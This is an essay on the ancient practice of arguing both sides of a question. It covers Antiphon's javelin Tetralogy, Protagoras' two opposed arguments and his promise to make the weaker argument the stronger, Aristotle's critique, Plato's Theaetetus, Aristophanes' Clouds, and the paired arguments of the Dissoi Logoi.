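# Arguing both sides, from the Sophists to the Pyrrhonian skeptics, and what it suggests about machine argument

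## What it means to argue both sides, and who did it

Arguing both sides means that one speaker, or one school, makes the case for and against the same claim. The sophists, professional teachers who toured the Greek cities in the fifth century BC, taught it. Plato's school later built a kind of skepticism on it, and Latin writers called it arguing *in utramque partem*, "to either side". Sextus Empiricus, its last major ancient practitioner, was still using it some six centuries after the sophists.

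The Athenian orator Antiphon (c. 480–411 BC) argued both sides of invented homicide trials in his *Tetralogies*, each a set of four speeches, two per side. In the second set, a youth at javelin practice hits another boy, who dies on the spot. In court, the boys' fathers agree that it was an accident but disagree about whose fault it was.

The dead boy's father says that the thrower killed his son and must be punished for killing by accident. The thrower's father answers that his son stood in his proper place and aimed at the target, and that the other boy ran into the javelin's path. He argues that the runner therefore caused his own death and has already been punished for his mistake. The dead boy's father then says that the master in charge had just told his son to collect the javelins, so the thrower threw at the wrong moment. He adds that even if running across was a mistake, both boys'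 mistakes caused the death, and since his son has been punished with death, the thrower should not go free. The thrower's father replies that if the master called the boy across, the master is to blame. He also says that the other youths were throwing javelins too, and missed the boy only because he did not run in front of theirs. Antiphon ends the speeches there and gives no verdict.

The fathers have produced opposed arguments (Greek *antilogia*), which are two arguments, set side by side, whose conclusions cannot both be true. Both conclusions can still be false, as they would be if the master, rather than the thrower or the boy himself, was responsible for the boy's death. Refuting one father's case therefore does not establish the other's.

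When two people disagree, each is attached to a conclusion, and one case may sound better because its speaker is cleverer or had more time to prepare. When Antiphon writes for both fathers, the same ability is behind both speeches, so any remaining difference is more likely to come from the question itself, though an author can still favor one side, knowingly or not. He also need not believe either conclusion, and readers can't tell his opinion from the speeches. Real trials rarely allow this comparison. About a hundred Athenian court speeches survive, and Bers and Lanni point out in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* (2003) that almost none comes with the opponent's reply. A language model, which is an AI system trained on text, can argue for whatever position it is given, so it can write both sides on request.

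Dialectic, a closely related practice, is argument by question and answer that draws its premises from what the other party accepts. Here too the arguer can stay uncommitted. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) explains, when a skeptic in such an exchange concludes that something is not so, the skeptic means only that this follows from the other party's premises.

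### Persuasive force, rational support and truth

An argument can be good in its persuasive force or in its rational support. Persuasive force is how far the argument moves a particular audience, which one could measure by polling jurors before and after a speech. Rational support is how far the argument gives good reason to accept its conclusion, whether or not it moves anyone. Whether the conclusion is true is a separate question, and depends on what happened.

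The thrower's father tells the jury that if he loses his son, he will spend the rest of his life longing for death. This plea may well win votes, but it is irrelevant to who caused the accident, so it has persuasive force without rational support.

A well-supported conclusion can also be false, as a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) shows. Several eyewitnesses identify Leon as a thief. The defense then shows that Leon has an identical twin, Pantaleon, who was in the area at the time, and that Pantaleon is a known thief while Leon has a clean record. The evidence now favors Leon's innocence, so a juror who acquits him has judged sensibly. But Leon may still have committed the theft, and if he did, a juror who convicts him out of dislike for his face has reached a true conclusion with no support.

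Most of the ancient quarrel over arguing both sides was about how often the more convincing case is also the better supported one, and how often well-supported conclusions are true. If both are usually so, someone who hears both cases and accepts the more convincing one will do well on the whole. If how convincing a case is depends mainly on the speaker's skill, the listener learns only who speaks better. And if a good enough speaker can always match one case with another, the listener has to ask whether the two are equally well supported or only feel that way.

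Greek vocabulary does not neatly separate force from support, since the word *pithanon*, "persuasive", can mean that something does move a person or that it deserves to. The Academic philosopher Carneades used the persuasive impression, one that appears true and survives checking, as his guide to acting without certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as meaning an impression that deserves to persuade. He still separated persuasiveness from truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism*, he held that an impression is true or false in relation to the object it comes from, and convincing or unconvincing in relation to the person who has it.

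The term equipollence (*isostheneia*, literally "equal weight") is similarly loose. It can mean that opposed arguments are equally credible or that they appear to be. Someone who reports that two arguments appear equal has said much less than someone who claims that they are equal. Skeptics respond to equipollence by suspending judgment (*epochē*), which means neither accepting nor rejecting a claim after considering it.

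### The people and their dates

Two groups of skeptics matter most here, the Academics and the Pyrrhonists. The Academic skeptics were members of Plato's Academy, from Arcesilaus to Philo of Larissa, who led it from about 110 to 79 BC. They argued against every claim to certain knowledge. The Pyrrhonists named themselves after Pyrrho of Elis (c. 360–270 BC), although the movement as Sextus describes it owes more to Aenesidemus, who left the Academy in the first century BC because he found it too willing to affirm things. Pyrrhonists say that tranquillity (*ataraxia*, freedom from disturbance) follows suspension of judgment. Their opponent is the dogmatist, Sextus' word for anyone who asserts, on the strength of argument, how things really are. A dogmatist in this sense could be quite willing to consider alternatives.

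| Who | Dates | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Protagoras | c. 490–420 BC | Sophist from Abdera, famous for saying that every matter has two opposed arguments |
| Author of the *Dissoi Logoi* ("Double Arguments") | late 5th century BC | Unknown writer of a short set of paired arguments, mostly on moral terms |
| Plato | c. 428–347 BC | Founder of the Academy, whose dialogues set Socrates against the sophists |
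| Aristotle | 384–322 BC | Plato's student, who held that working through the difficulties in a question helps one recognize the answer |
| Arcesilaus | c. 316–241 BC | Head of the Academy who turned it skeptical and argued against whatever his listeners proposed |
| Carneades | c. 214–129 BC | Later head of the Academy, said to have spoken at Rome for justice one day and against it the next |
| Cicero | 106–43 BC | Roman statesman who put the Academic arguments into Latin and looked for the view most likely to be true |
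| Sextus Empiricus | 2nd or 3rd century AD | Physician whose books hold the fullest surviving account of Pyrrhonism |

### Why Athens rewarded skill on either side

Athens had no public prosecutors and no police force to investigate crimes. A man with a grievance brought the case himself and, as Bers and Lanni describe, normally delivered his own speech, though he could pay a speechwriter to help prepare it. A water-clock limited his time. Some private cases took less than an hour, and no trial ran past a day. The presiding magistrate, an amateur chosen by lot, neither stopped speakers from wandering off the point nor told the jury what the law was.

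The jurors were laymen too, and there were a great many of them: at least 201, and in some important cases as many as 2,001. They voted as soon as the speeches ended, with no formal deliberation. A majority settled the matter, the jury gave no reasons, and nobody could appeal. (The jury sizes are fourth-century figures, and most of the surviving court speeches are also from that century, so the picture for Protagoras' own lifetime is partly an inference backwards.)

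Under rules like these, the outcome depended almost entirely on the speeches. A man who prosecuted one year might have to defend himself the next, and a speechwriter could sell his help to either party. Even a litigant who argued only one side had to anticipate the other, because he had few chances to reply. In Antiphon, the dead boy's father complains that he wasted half his opportunities as prosecutor because he never imagined the defense would have an answer. A prosecutor in a public case who won less than a fifth of the votes also owed a fine of 1,000 drachmas, which Bers and Lanni put at perhaps 500 days' wages for a skilled workman.

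Citizens needed the same skill in politics, before a larger crowd. They voted in the Assembly on nearly every public decision, from war and peace to whether someone deserved a free dinner. For much of the classical period their meeting place, the Pnyx, held about 6,000 people, according to the Dickinson College Commentaries. Any citizen could speak. Dēmos, an online publication on Athenian democracy, cites the standing invitation "Who wishes to address the Assembly?" but notes that listeners could be harsh on speakers they thought unqualified. Speakers debated what would happen if the city did one thing or another. Nobody could establish that in advance, so they argued from what was likely, and an ingenious speaker could often find a plausible argument for either course.

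The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the demand for training in persuasion to the growth of participatory democracy. Argument was also entertainment. In one of Plato's dialogues, the sophist Hippias says he regularly goes to the Olympic Games to compete at question and answer and has never lost.

### How much of this survives

Almost everything the sophists wrote is lost. We know Protagoras from a few quoted sentences and from reports by people who mostly disagreed with him. The fullest are Plato's, and Plato was trying hard to show that Socrates had not been a sophist. He gives Protagoras a long and dignified speech on the origins of morality, but he writes as an opponent, and where he has Socrates explain what Protagoras must have meant, it is hard to tell where the reporting stops. Aristotle mentions Protagoras' claim to make the weaker argument the stronger and says people were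 right to condemn him for it.

Even the friendlier stories have odd sources. Plutarch, writing some five centuries after the event, says that the Athenian statesman Pericles spent a whole day with Protagoras discussing whether the javelin, the thrower or the umpires should be held responsible for a fatal javelin accident. The case is so close to Antiphon's that both probably come from a common stock of problems. But as Bonazzi (2023) notes in *The Turn to Language*, Plutarch introduces the story as one of those that Pericles' son spread to ridicule his father.

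The skeptical Academy presents a different problem, because Arcesilaus wrote nothing and Carneades left only some letters, which are lost. Clitomachus, a student of Carneades who later led the school, could never work out what, if anything, his teacher endorsed. Modern readers depend largely on Cicero, who was born about twenty years after Carneades died, and on Sextus, who lived some three centuries after Carneades. Cicero studied with Philo, so he knew the school from inside. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that practically none of the books he relied on survive, so there is no way to check how much he changed. Sextus is more reliable on his own school than on the Academics, whom he probably treats unfairly.

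Diogenes Laertius, who compiled lives of the philosophers, wrongly credits Arcesilaus as the first to argue both sides of a question. Sophists had been doing it well over a century earlier.

### What people have concluded from it

The least controversial conclusion is that arguing both sides trains speakers. Antiphon's speeches were probably models for students to memorize, and a student who had learned all four could speak for either father. Bonazzi thinks it a mistake to treat the practice only as training. On his account, the methods that helped a sophist's pupils win were also a way to examine questions without evident answers, such as who is responsible when everyone agrees on what happened.

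Others argued both sides to find the better view. Cicero set philosophical positions against one another to see which was the most defensible, and thought it better to adopt a view that was likely to be true than to remain unconvinced by either side. But Arcesilaus had earlier argued for and against every position that came up so that his listeners would find it easier to accept neither side. The Pyrrhonists also suspended judgment, and said that this brought them tranquillity, though they had not done it for that purpose.

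The remaining conclusion, and the one closest to Plato's suspicion of the sophists, is that being convinced is poor evidence of being right if a skilled speaker can make either side convincing. The fathers in Antiphon each say something like this about the other. The dead boy's father warns the jury against "a tale more plausible than true", and the thrower's father warns that appearances favor the clever speaker.

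All of these conclusions allow for arguing both sides as training, but the other conclusions are harder to combine. Nobody can both adopt the better-supported answer to a question and suspend judgment on it. And if persuasion is no guide to truth, Cicero needs some other way to tell which side is better supported.

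## Protagoras on opposed arguments and the weaker argument

Protagoras said that every matter has two opposed arguments, and he promised to make the weaker argument the stronger. Nothing he wrote about either survives. Diogenes Laertius reports the first statement in his *Vitae philosophorum* ("Lives of the Philosophers"), written more than six centuries after Protagoras died. Aristotle reports the promise in the *Rhetoric*, written within about a century of Protagoras's death, but he mentions it to condemn it.

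### Two arguments on every matter

According to Diogenes, Protagoras was the first to hold that every question has two opposed sides, and the first to argue that way himself. Diogenes also lists two books of opposing arguments among Protagoras' works and says that Protagoras started debating contests.

How bold the remark is depends on what Protagoras meant by *logos*, a Greek word that can mean a statement, an account or an argument. If he meant statements, he said only that people can deny whatever someone else asserts, but if he meant arguments, he said that there is always some reason to offer on either side. The Roman philosopher Seneca attributes a stronger claim to him, that one can argue both sides of any question equally well, including whether every question has two sides. The passage appears in *Protagoras*, a collection of ancient reports on his teaching. Keeling (2013), in *Aristotle,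 Protagoras, and Contradiction*, treats equal weight between the two sides as the traditional reading, but points out that nothing in Diogenes requires it.

If "equally well" in Seneca's version means "with equally good reasons", then applying the claim to itself makes the case that some questions have only one good side as strong as the case that all questions have two. Protagoras could still be right, but nobody would have more reason to agree with him than to disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the sophists suggests a looser reading, that a great many matters have two sides. That looser claim was enough for a teacher whose pupils were headed for the courts.

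Protagoras declined to answer one question, whether the gods exist. He opened a book on the gods by saying that he could not know, and the reasons he gave were that the subject is obscure and life is short. A Pyrrhonist would instead have pointed to equally strong arguments on each side.

Diogenes tells a story, probably invented, about a matched pair of arguments. Protagoras charged a hundred minae, or 10,000 drachmas, about 5,000 days' pay for a skilled workman at Bers and Lanni's estimate of wages. His pupil Euathlus refused to pay because he had not yet won a case. Protagoras replied that if he sued, Euathlus would have to pay whatever the result. If Euathlus lost, he would owe the fee under the court's ruling, and if he won, he would owe it because he had now won a case. *Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* (2002) presents this story alongside another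 version, in which the teacher is Corax and his pupil Tisias argues that he need not pay in either case. If Tisias wins, the court has ruled that he owes nothing, and if he loses, he still has not won a case.

Each man relies on the verdict when it would favor him and on their agreement when it would not. Their arguments match because neither man says whether the verdict or the agreement takes priority, so a judge can break the tie by deciding which does.

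### The strong man and the weak man

Aristotle illustrates the promise about the weaker argument with a defense from likelihood that he found in a handbook by Corax, a half-legendary Sicilian teacher of rhetoric. A weak man on trial for assault can say he was unlikely to attack anybody because he is weak. A strong man can't say that, so he says he was unlikely to do it because he knew everyone would suspect him.

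Aristotle accepts the weak man's argument from likelihood as genuine but calls the strong man's only apparent, because it treats what is likely in one respect as likely without qualification. He compares it to the playwright Agathon's joke that improbable things will probably happen, since they often do. Someone might conclude from this that the improbable is probable. It is probable that some improbable thing will happen, but each particular one remains improbable. In the same way, the strong man's fear of suspicion, taken alone, does count against his guilt, but the jurors have to judge how likely he was to attack given everything they know about him, including his strength.

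An example with invented numbers shows how strong the argument is. Suppose that a hundred strong men and a hundred weak men each have a quarrel with the victim, and that 20 of the strong men and 2 of the weak men would attack him if they gave no thought to suspicion. If fear of suspicion stops 8 of the strong men and none of the weak men, 12 strong men would still attack. A strong man is then less likely to attack than his strength alone would suggest, but still six times as likely as a weak one. His argument gives the jury some reason to doubt his guilt, but he presents it as enough to acquit him.

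*Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* defends the strong man's argument against Aristotle. People think about how their actions will look, so a man can act differently because he knows everyone would suspect him. That is correct, so "spurious" is too harsh a word for the argument. But, as the paper concedes, a man who knows he would look too obvious a suspect might attack for that reason, and a prosecutor can say so. The defense can then answer that he would have foreseen this too. Jurors can't work out where to stop from the argument alone, so they would need evidence about how far ahead this man actually thinks.

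The defense appears in full in Antiphon's First Tetralogy, a murder case without a clear witness. The prosecutor tells the jury that clever criminals cover their tracks, so they must trust any indication of what is likely, and the defendant was the dead man's known enemy. The defendant replies that if his enmity makes him the likely suspect now, he was even more likely to have foreseen this and held back. He adds that other people hated the man just as much and could kill him knowing that someone else would be blamed.

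Even an argument from what Aristotle would count as a genuine likelihood can favor the guilty party. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates describes a weak but brave man who beats up a strong coward and steals his cloak. In court the coward, too embarrassed to admit what happened, says that he had several attackers. The weak man says that the two of them were alone, and asks how someone his size could have attacked someone so big.

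### The javelin

The assault case is a dispute about what happened, since everyone knows what assault is but nobody can establish the facts. In the javelin accident the facts are known, and people disagree about what to call it. In Plutarch's story about such an accident, Pericles and Protagoras wanted to know who or what was to blame according to "the most correct reasoning". Blaming the javelin itself was less strange than it sounds, because Athens had a court for trying objects that had killed someone.

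The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020) suggests that different explanations of a death by javelin suit different people. A physician will name the javelin as the cause, an umpire will blame the thrower, and an organizer of the games will blame the umpires. These answers are not yet opposed arguments, since a javelin can cause a death for which the umpires are to blame. They become opposed when someone has to decide a single question, such as whether the thrower should be punished, and one side must argue yes and the other no.

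Antiphon's Second Tetralogy, which some scholars doubt he wrote, puts that question to a jury. The dead boy's father speaks briefly at first because he expects no dispute. He says the facts are agreed and the law has already settled such cases. The thrower's father then agrees with him on almost every fact but denies the charge. In the Perseus Digital Library's translation, he says his son "made a hit, it is true, but killed no one".

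| | Dead boy's father | Thrower's father |
|---|---|---|
| Did the javelin hit and kill the boy? | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone intend it? | No | No |
| Why was the boy in the way? | The master had called for the javelins | He ran across at the wrong moment |
| Whose mistake was it? | The thrower's, or both boys' | The dead boy's, or the master's |
| Did the thrower kill him? | Yes, by accident | No |

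The thrower's father reaches his surprising conclusion from the agreed facts by asking who made the mistake. He argues that an accident happens when someone fails at what he is trying to do. His son threw properly and missed only because the other boy ran in front of the target, while that boy was trying to cross safely and misjudged the moment. The runner's failure therefore led to the death. The father concedes that he would have no defense if the javelin had flown outside its proper area.

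The dead boy's father ridicules this. On the defense's account, he says, the boy who threw the javelin hurt nobody, while the boy who never touched it ran it through his own side. He thinks he would sound more believable if he accused the thrower of murder. But he then argues that the thrower also made a mistake by throwing when he did. His opening speech had treated hitting the boy as enough to prove the charge, but now he is arguing about whose mistake it was, as the defense wants.

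Both fathers even rely on the same law, which forbids killing "justly or unjustly". The dead boy's father takes it to cover a thrower who meant no harm. The thrower's father answers that his son did not kill the boy, so the law does not apply to him. The prohibition has puzzled scholars because Athenian law recognized some homicides as lawful. Gagarin objects that the usual explanations neglect the arguments in which the speakers cite the law.

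According to *Action, Error, and Responsibility in Antiphon's Second Tetralogy*, the speeches are probably the most sophisticated treatment of responsibility in surviving Greek literature before Aristotle. They are also a good example of a weaker argument being made stronger honestly. The thrower's father hides no fact, and he distinguishes between causing a death and being at fault for it, a distinction that a court ought to consider. A juror can accept it and still convict, for instance because a careful thrower would have looked first.

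### What "weaker" and "stronger" mean

Protagoras' promise is often translated into English as "making the worse argument seem the better", as in Richard McKeon's edition of Aristotle. *Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* reports that the rhetoric scholar Edward Schiappa objects to this translation because the Greek contains no word for "seem", and *hēttō* and *kreittō* are closer to "weaker" and "stronger". In the English version Protagoras appears to admit to deception, but the Greek doesn't specify in what way the argument is weak.

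The "weaker argument" could mean the morally worse one, as Protagoras' enemies took it, or the less convincing one, the side that would lose if the jury voted now. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the sophists favors the second reading and discusses how much Protagoras was promising. He can hardly have promised that the weaker side would always win, since his pupils would then have won every case. And if he had promised only to make a weak case a little stronger, nobody would have paid him a hundred minae. According to the entry, he promised something in between, that in suitable circumstances he could find arguments that turned the losing side into the winning one.

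Whether Aristotle was right to condemn this depends on how the speaker strengthens the case. He can make it more persuasive without giving it better support, as the strong man does when he makes a modest reason sound decisive. He can also give it better rational support, as the lawyer does when he discovers that Leon has an identical twin. Protagoras' promise is worded broadly enough to cover both the dishonest method and the honest one.

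On a third reading, the stronger argument is the more useful one. Bonazzi and the encyclopedia's entry on Protagoras both support this view, which holds that several positions usually have some merit and that the skill lies in finding the one best suited to the situation. This gives Protagoras a more respectable role, but it requires an account of what makes one position better suited than another. Schiappa reads Protagoras politically, as wanting to help the weak displace the old order. He bases this reading on Aristophanes' *Clouds*, which is risky because Aristophanes was mocking this kind of teaching.

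### The *Clouds*

Aristophanes staged the *Clouds* in 423 BC, while Protagoras was probably still alive, but he made Socrates, not Protagoras, the teacher. In the play, an old farmer named Strepsiades is in debt because of his son's passion for horses. He has heard that Socrates' school keeps two arguments, the stronger and the weaker, and that the weaker one wins with an unjust case. He wants to learn the weaker one to avoid paying his debts.

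Strepsiades' lessons begin with grammatical gender, which Protagoras also taught. Socrates tells him that *kardopos*, "kneading trough", is feminine and so ought to be *kardopē*. When a creditor later says *kardopos*, the usual Athenian word, Strepsiades calls him ignorant and refuses to repay him.

The two arguments also appear on stage as characters. The Stronger praises old-fashioned discipline, the Weaker refutes him, and the son, Pheidippides, becomes the Weaker's pupil. He then beats his father, Strepsiades, and argues that he is right to. Strepsiades used to beat him for his own good, he says, and old men are in their second childhood, so they need it too. He adds that a man once persuaded people to adopt the custom against beating fathers, so he can propose a new one, and that young roosters fight their fathers. Strepsiades asks why he doesn't also eat dung and sleep on a perch, but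 eventually admits that his son has a point. Strepsiades changes his mind only when Pheidippides offers to prove that he may beat his mother as well, and then burns the school down.

Aristophanes' Clouds is weak evidence about Protagoras, since comedy exaggerates and the play's target is Socrates, but it does show what Athenians feared from such teaching. Strepsiades cannot find what is wrong with the argument for beating fathers, and rejects it only because he can't stand its consequences. He had wanted an argument that would win whatever the merits of the case, and never considered that someone might use one on him.

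### "Man is the measure" and Plato's defense

Plato gives Protagoras a better defense in the *Theaetetus*, but it rests on another of Protagoras's sayings. Protagoras began his book *Truth* by declaring that man is the measure of all things, of what is and of what is not. Plato takes this to mean that things are for each person as they appear to that person. If the wind feels cold to one man and warm to another, it is cold for the first and warm for the second. Plato then extends this from sensations to every belief.

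Democritus, and later Plato, objected that the thesis refutes itself. If every belief is true, then the belief that the thesis is false is also true, so the thesis is false. Protagoras can reply that the objection leaves out the qualifier "for someone." His opponent's belief is true for the opponent, so the thesis is false for the opponent, but it can still be true for Protagoras.

In his *Metaphysics*, Aristotle goes further, arguing that if all beliefs are true, then everything is both true and false, and the same thing will be a man, a wall and a warship. As Keeling points out, this doesn't follow unless people disagree about everything, and nobody believes that Socrates is a warship. Keeling proposes that Aristotle is also relying, without saying so, on Protagoras' other saying, that every matter has two opposed accounts. If both accounts are always true, then every contradiction is true.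 Aristotle himself describes the way to avoid this conclusion, which is to say only that things are as they appear for the person to whom they appear, at that time and under those conditions.

The escape costs Protagoras his opposed arguments. "The wind is cold for me" and "the wind is warm for you" can both be true, so they are not opposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the sophists concludes that his remark about opposed arguments cannot have been a statement of relativism. If two people never really disagree, there is also little point in paying someone to teach debate. So Protagoras seems to need disagreement for his teaching, and to lose it when he defends his thesis. (Sextus, who might have welcomed a fellow doubter, classed him as a dogmatist.)

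Plato has Socrates answer for Protagoras, who is dead by the time of the conversation. On this account, nobody has false beliefs, so the wise man's work is to replace worse appearances with better ones. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one. Neither is mistaken, but health is the better condition, and a doctor can bring it about with drugs. A sophist does the same for his pupils with words. Whatever seems just to a city is just for it as long as the city thinks so, but a good orator can make sound policies seem just in place of harmful ones.

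This would make the promise about the weaker argument harmless, or even admirable, but it depends on what "better" means. The encyclopedia gives the example of a city that thinks it right to ignore its obligations to other cities, until a speaker persuades it that keeping treaties serves its long-term interest. If "better" means whatever the citizens judge better afterwards, then an orator who talks them into a disastrous war has improved them too, as long as they stay pleased with it. If it means what is really in their interest, then they can be wrong about it, which contradicts Protagoras's claim that man is the measure of all things.

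Later in the dialogue Socrates makes a similar point about the future. A patient thinks he is about to have a fever, and his doctor thinks he is not. The predictions can't both come true, and the doctor's is more likely to. Socrates adds that Protagoras would claim to predict better than a layman which arguments will persuade a court, since he could hardly have charged for lessons otherwise.

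## The Dissoi Logoi: paired arguments on good, seemly, just and true

None of Protagoras' paired arguments survives, but a set by an unknown author survives in the *Dissoi Logoi*, or "double arguments", a title scholars took from the opening words. The author wrote in Doric, the dialect of Sparta and many Greek cities in Sicily and southern Italy, with some Ionic and Attic forms.

Modern editors divide the text into nine sections. In the first four the author gives opposed arguments about good and bad, seemly and shameful, just and unjust, and true and false. He then asks whether mad and sane people say and do the same things, and whether anyone can teach wisdom and excellence. In the last three sections he argues one side only, claiming that cities should not choose officials by lot, that a single skill equips a man to speak on any subject, and that memory is worth training. The text breaks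 off during the advice on memory, and most manuscripts have a note there saying that the rest is missing.

### When the author wrote

Most scholars date the text to about 400 BC. Their main evidence is a list of victories in section 1. The author says he will start with the most recent, and the first he lists is Sparta's victory over Athens and its allies, which most readers take to be the one that ended the Peloponnesian War in 404 BC. *On the Unity of the Dissoi Logoi* (Wolfsdorf 2020) accordingly dates the text to within about a decade of that war. Some scholars add that the author must have written before the Corinthian War of the 390s, or he would have mentioned it.

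In his new edition of the *Dissoi Logoi* with commentary, Molinelli (2018) argues that the text was written between 355 and 338 BC. He finds a close parallel between section 7 and Isocrates' speech *Areopagiticus*, written in 355, because both object to choosing officials by lot on democratic grounds. He also thinks the mixed dialect is a form of common Doric that spread in the late fourth century. He sets the latest date at the battle of Chaeronea in 338 because the author never mentions Macedonian power.

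A parallel does not show who borrowed from whom, and Molinelli allows that someone could have rewritten an older text in the later dialect. He also refuses to draw conclusions from the text's omission of the Corinthian War but relies on its omission of Macedon. A writer in the 350s would also have been describing a victory some fifty years old as the most recent. The earlier date is more likely, though not certain.

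Thomas Conley proposed in 1985 that the Dissoi Logoi is Byzantine, citing how closely its opening resembles Sextus' book on ethics. Wolfsdorf finds this implausible. The text quotes lines of verse that survive nowhere else, and it names the followers of Anaxagoras as teachers of wisdom, which hardly any other ancient writer does. A forger would also have had little reason to write in such an odd dialect when a plainer one would have looked more authentic.

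### Good and bad

In each of the first four sections, the author first defends an identity thesis, that two opposites are the same thing, and then a difference thesis, that they are different.

He opens section 1 by reporting that some people say good and bad are the same, and that the same thing is good for some and bad for others, or good for a person at one time and bad at another. He says he agrees. Food, drink and sex are bad for the sick but good for the healthy. Illness is bad for patients and good for doctors, and death is bad for the dying but good for undertakers. A shipwreck ruins the owner and brings work to the shipbuilder. The mythical victory of the gods over the Giants was good for the gods and bad for the Giants.

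He then turns to people who say that good and bad differ in fact as much as in name, and says that he agrees with them too. If the two were the same, he argues, nobody could tell which things were good and which were bad. He imagines questioning a defender of the identity thesis about whether his parents ever did him any good. The man answers that they did him a great deal. In that case, if good and bad are the same, he owes them a great deal of harm. (This follows Molinelli's Greek text. In Robinson's translation, *Contrasting Arguments* (1979), the question is what good the man has done his parents, which makes it harder to see why he should owe them anything.)

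By the same reasoning, anyone who has helped his relatives has harmed them, and anyone who has harmed his enemies has done them a favor. People should pity beggars for their many troubles and congratulate them on their many blessings, and the king of Persia may be no better off than a beggar. The author then returns to his first examples and argues that, if good and bad are the same, being ill is good for the patient as well. He ends by saying that he is not trying to explain what the good is, only to show that it is not the same as the bad.

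The case for the identity thesis goes two steps beyond its examples:

1. Illness is bad for the patient and good for the doctor.
2. So illness is both good and bad.
3. So good and bad are the same thing.

The first statement can be true. The second leaves out whom illness is good for and whom it is bad for, which makes two compatible facts look like a contradiction. The third does not follow even from the second, because one thing can have two different properties, just as every coin with a head also has a tail on the opposite side.

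The argument about parents works only against someone who accepts the third statement, since only he has to let "harm" replace "good" wherever he uses it. Someone who accepts only the first statement can reply that his parents did what was good for him, so he owes them what is good for them. The Dissoi Logoi never gives an example of something both good and bad for the same person at the same time and in the same way.

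Molinelli and Wolfsdorf disagree about which side makes the mistake. Molinelli thinks the identity side makes a sensible claim about what is good for whom, and the difference side distorts it by leaving out the "for whom". Wolfsdorf thinks the identity side leaves it out too, moving from "food is good for the healthy" to "food is good". Otherwise, he argues, the difference side would have nothing to object to. The wording partly supports each reading. The author includes "good for some and bad for others" when he states the identity thesis, but he also says that good and bad are the same, which no example of this kind can establish.

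The two sides no longer conflict once we restore "for whom", just as "the wind is cold for me" does not conflict with "the wind is warm for you". A shipwreck can be good for one man and bad for another, but being good for someone is still different from being bad for him. Nearly all the examples still hold when stated this way. They show that it is often useless to ask whether an event is good without saying for whom, but they don't rule out judging an event as a whole. A plague is still a disaster for the city even though undertakers make money from it.

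### Seemly and shameful

The Greek word *kalon*, "seemly" or "fine", can describe a handsome man or proper conduct, and in section 2 it mostly means what is socially acceptable. In some of the examples, whether an act is seemly depends on the circumstances. It is seemly for women to wash indoors but shameful for them to wash at a wrestling school. Running away from an enemy is shameful, but running away from the other competitors in a race is seemly. Fleeing a battle and winning a race are different acts, so anyone can condemn the first and admire the second without contradiction.

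The author also quotes verses in which the right moment makes things seemly and the wrong moment makes them shameful. He concludes that everything is seemly at the right moment. If "the right moment" just means a moment when the act is seemly, his conclusion is trivial. If it means more, he needs to show that every act has such a moment, and he doesn't try to.

His other examples are the customs of nine peoples, including these:

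| People | What they find seemly | How others see it |
|---|---|---|
| Spartans | Girls exercise, and go about without sleeves or tunics | Shameful to Ionians |
| Thessalians | A man slaughters and skins an ox himself | Slaves' work in Sicily |
| Thracians | Girls wear tattoos | A punishment for wrongdoers elsewhere |
| Scythians | A man drinks from the gilded skull of someone he has killed | No Greek would enter the same house as him |
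| Massagetae | Children eat their parents, as the finest kind of burial | Greeks would drive them out |
| Egyptians | Men weave, and women do the men's jobs | The reverse of Greek custom |

Molinelli thinks the author probably took much of this from the historian Herodotus.

The author imagines someone ordering all mankind to put whatever they consider shameful in one pile, and then to take from it whatever they consider seemly. The author thinks nothing would be left, because people disagree so much.

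The reply, in the argument that the seemly and the shameful are different, is that people can take away only what others have brought. If they bring horses, nobody leaves with anything else, and if they bring gold, nobody leaves with bronze, so it would be amazing if shameful things became seemly when people took them away. This assumes that a thing stays shameful wherever it goes, as gold stays gold. But being shameful may be more like being foreign. A Thracian is a foreigner in Athens but not at home, though the journey does not change him.

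The reply does not address a weakness in the experiment. The pile would disappear only if every practice that some people condemn had admirers somewhere, and nine peoples are too few to establish that. None of the nine admires betraying a friend, for instance.

Even if the pile did disappear, it would show how much people disagree and not who is right. Food can harm a sick man whether or not he thinks so, but "seemly for the Scythians" may mean only that the Scythians think it seemly, and they could be mistaken. To conclude that nothing is seemly or shameful in itself, the author would need another premise, such as that being seemly consists in local approval. That is plausible for sleeves and tattoos but much harder to accept for killing. (Sextus later used similar lists of customs to argue for suspending judgment.)

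### Just and unjust

The identity side has its best examples in the section on justice. The Dissoi Logoi suggests that it is just to deceive a parent, which most people think unjust, when a father needs medicine and refuses it, and you hide it in his food. In the same way, it argues that it is just to steal from a friend, which most people also think unjust, when he is in despair and about to kill himself with a sword. You may steal the sword, or take it by force if you arrive late.

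The Dissoi Logoi then gives more daring examples. If a man's enemies have jailed his father and sentenced him to death, the man may break through the prison wall to rescue him. A captive who has sworn to betray his city in return for his freedom should break his oath. If an invader is about to conquer Greece and only money can save it, the Greeks may take the treasures of Delphi and Olympia.

None of these cases depends on adding "for whom". Taking the sword is simply just, given what the man is about to do with it. The cases are good counterexamples to rules such as "never steal from a friend", but only if just and unjust are different. If taking the sword were also unjust, it would not be an exception to the rule. So the examples do not support the identity thesis, but they show that a word like "stealing" can leave out the facts that decide whether an act is just.

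The difference side never deals with these cases properly, and its arguments don't help a reader decide whether to steal the sword. The author asks again whether his opponent has ever treated his parents justly, and concludes that if so, he also treated them unjustly. He also dismisses the poets whom the identity side quotes in favor of just deception, saying that poets write to please and not to tell the truth.

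Xenophon has Socrates use the sword example in the *Memorabilia*, which he finished no earlier than 371 BC. Molinelli thinks the author took it from there, which would favor the later date. According to Molinelli, Robinson suggested that Xenophon might have borrowed from this text, or that both writers heard Socrates or drew on an earlier thinker.

### True and false

The identity thesis in section 4 is that the same statement is both true and false. The author argues that true and false statements use the same words, and that whether a statement is true or false depends on what happened. An accusation of temple robbery is true if the accused man did it and false if he did not. But he either did it or did not, so any particular accusation against him is either true or false, not both.

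In a better example, several people sit in a row and each says "I am an initiate", meaning a member of a cult with secret rites. They all say the same thing, but only one of them is telling the truth.

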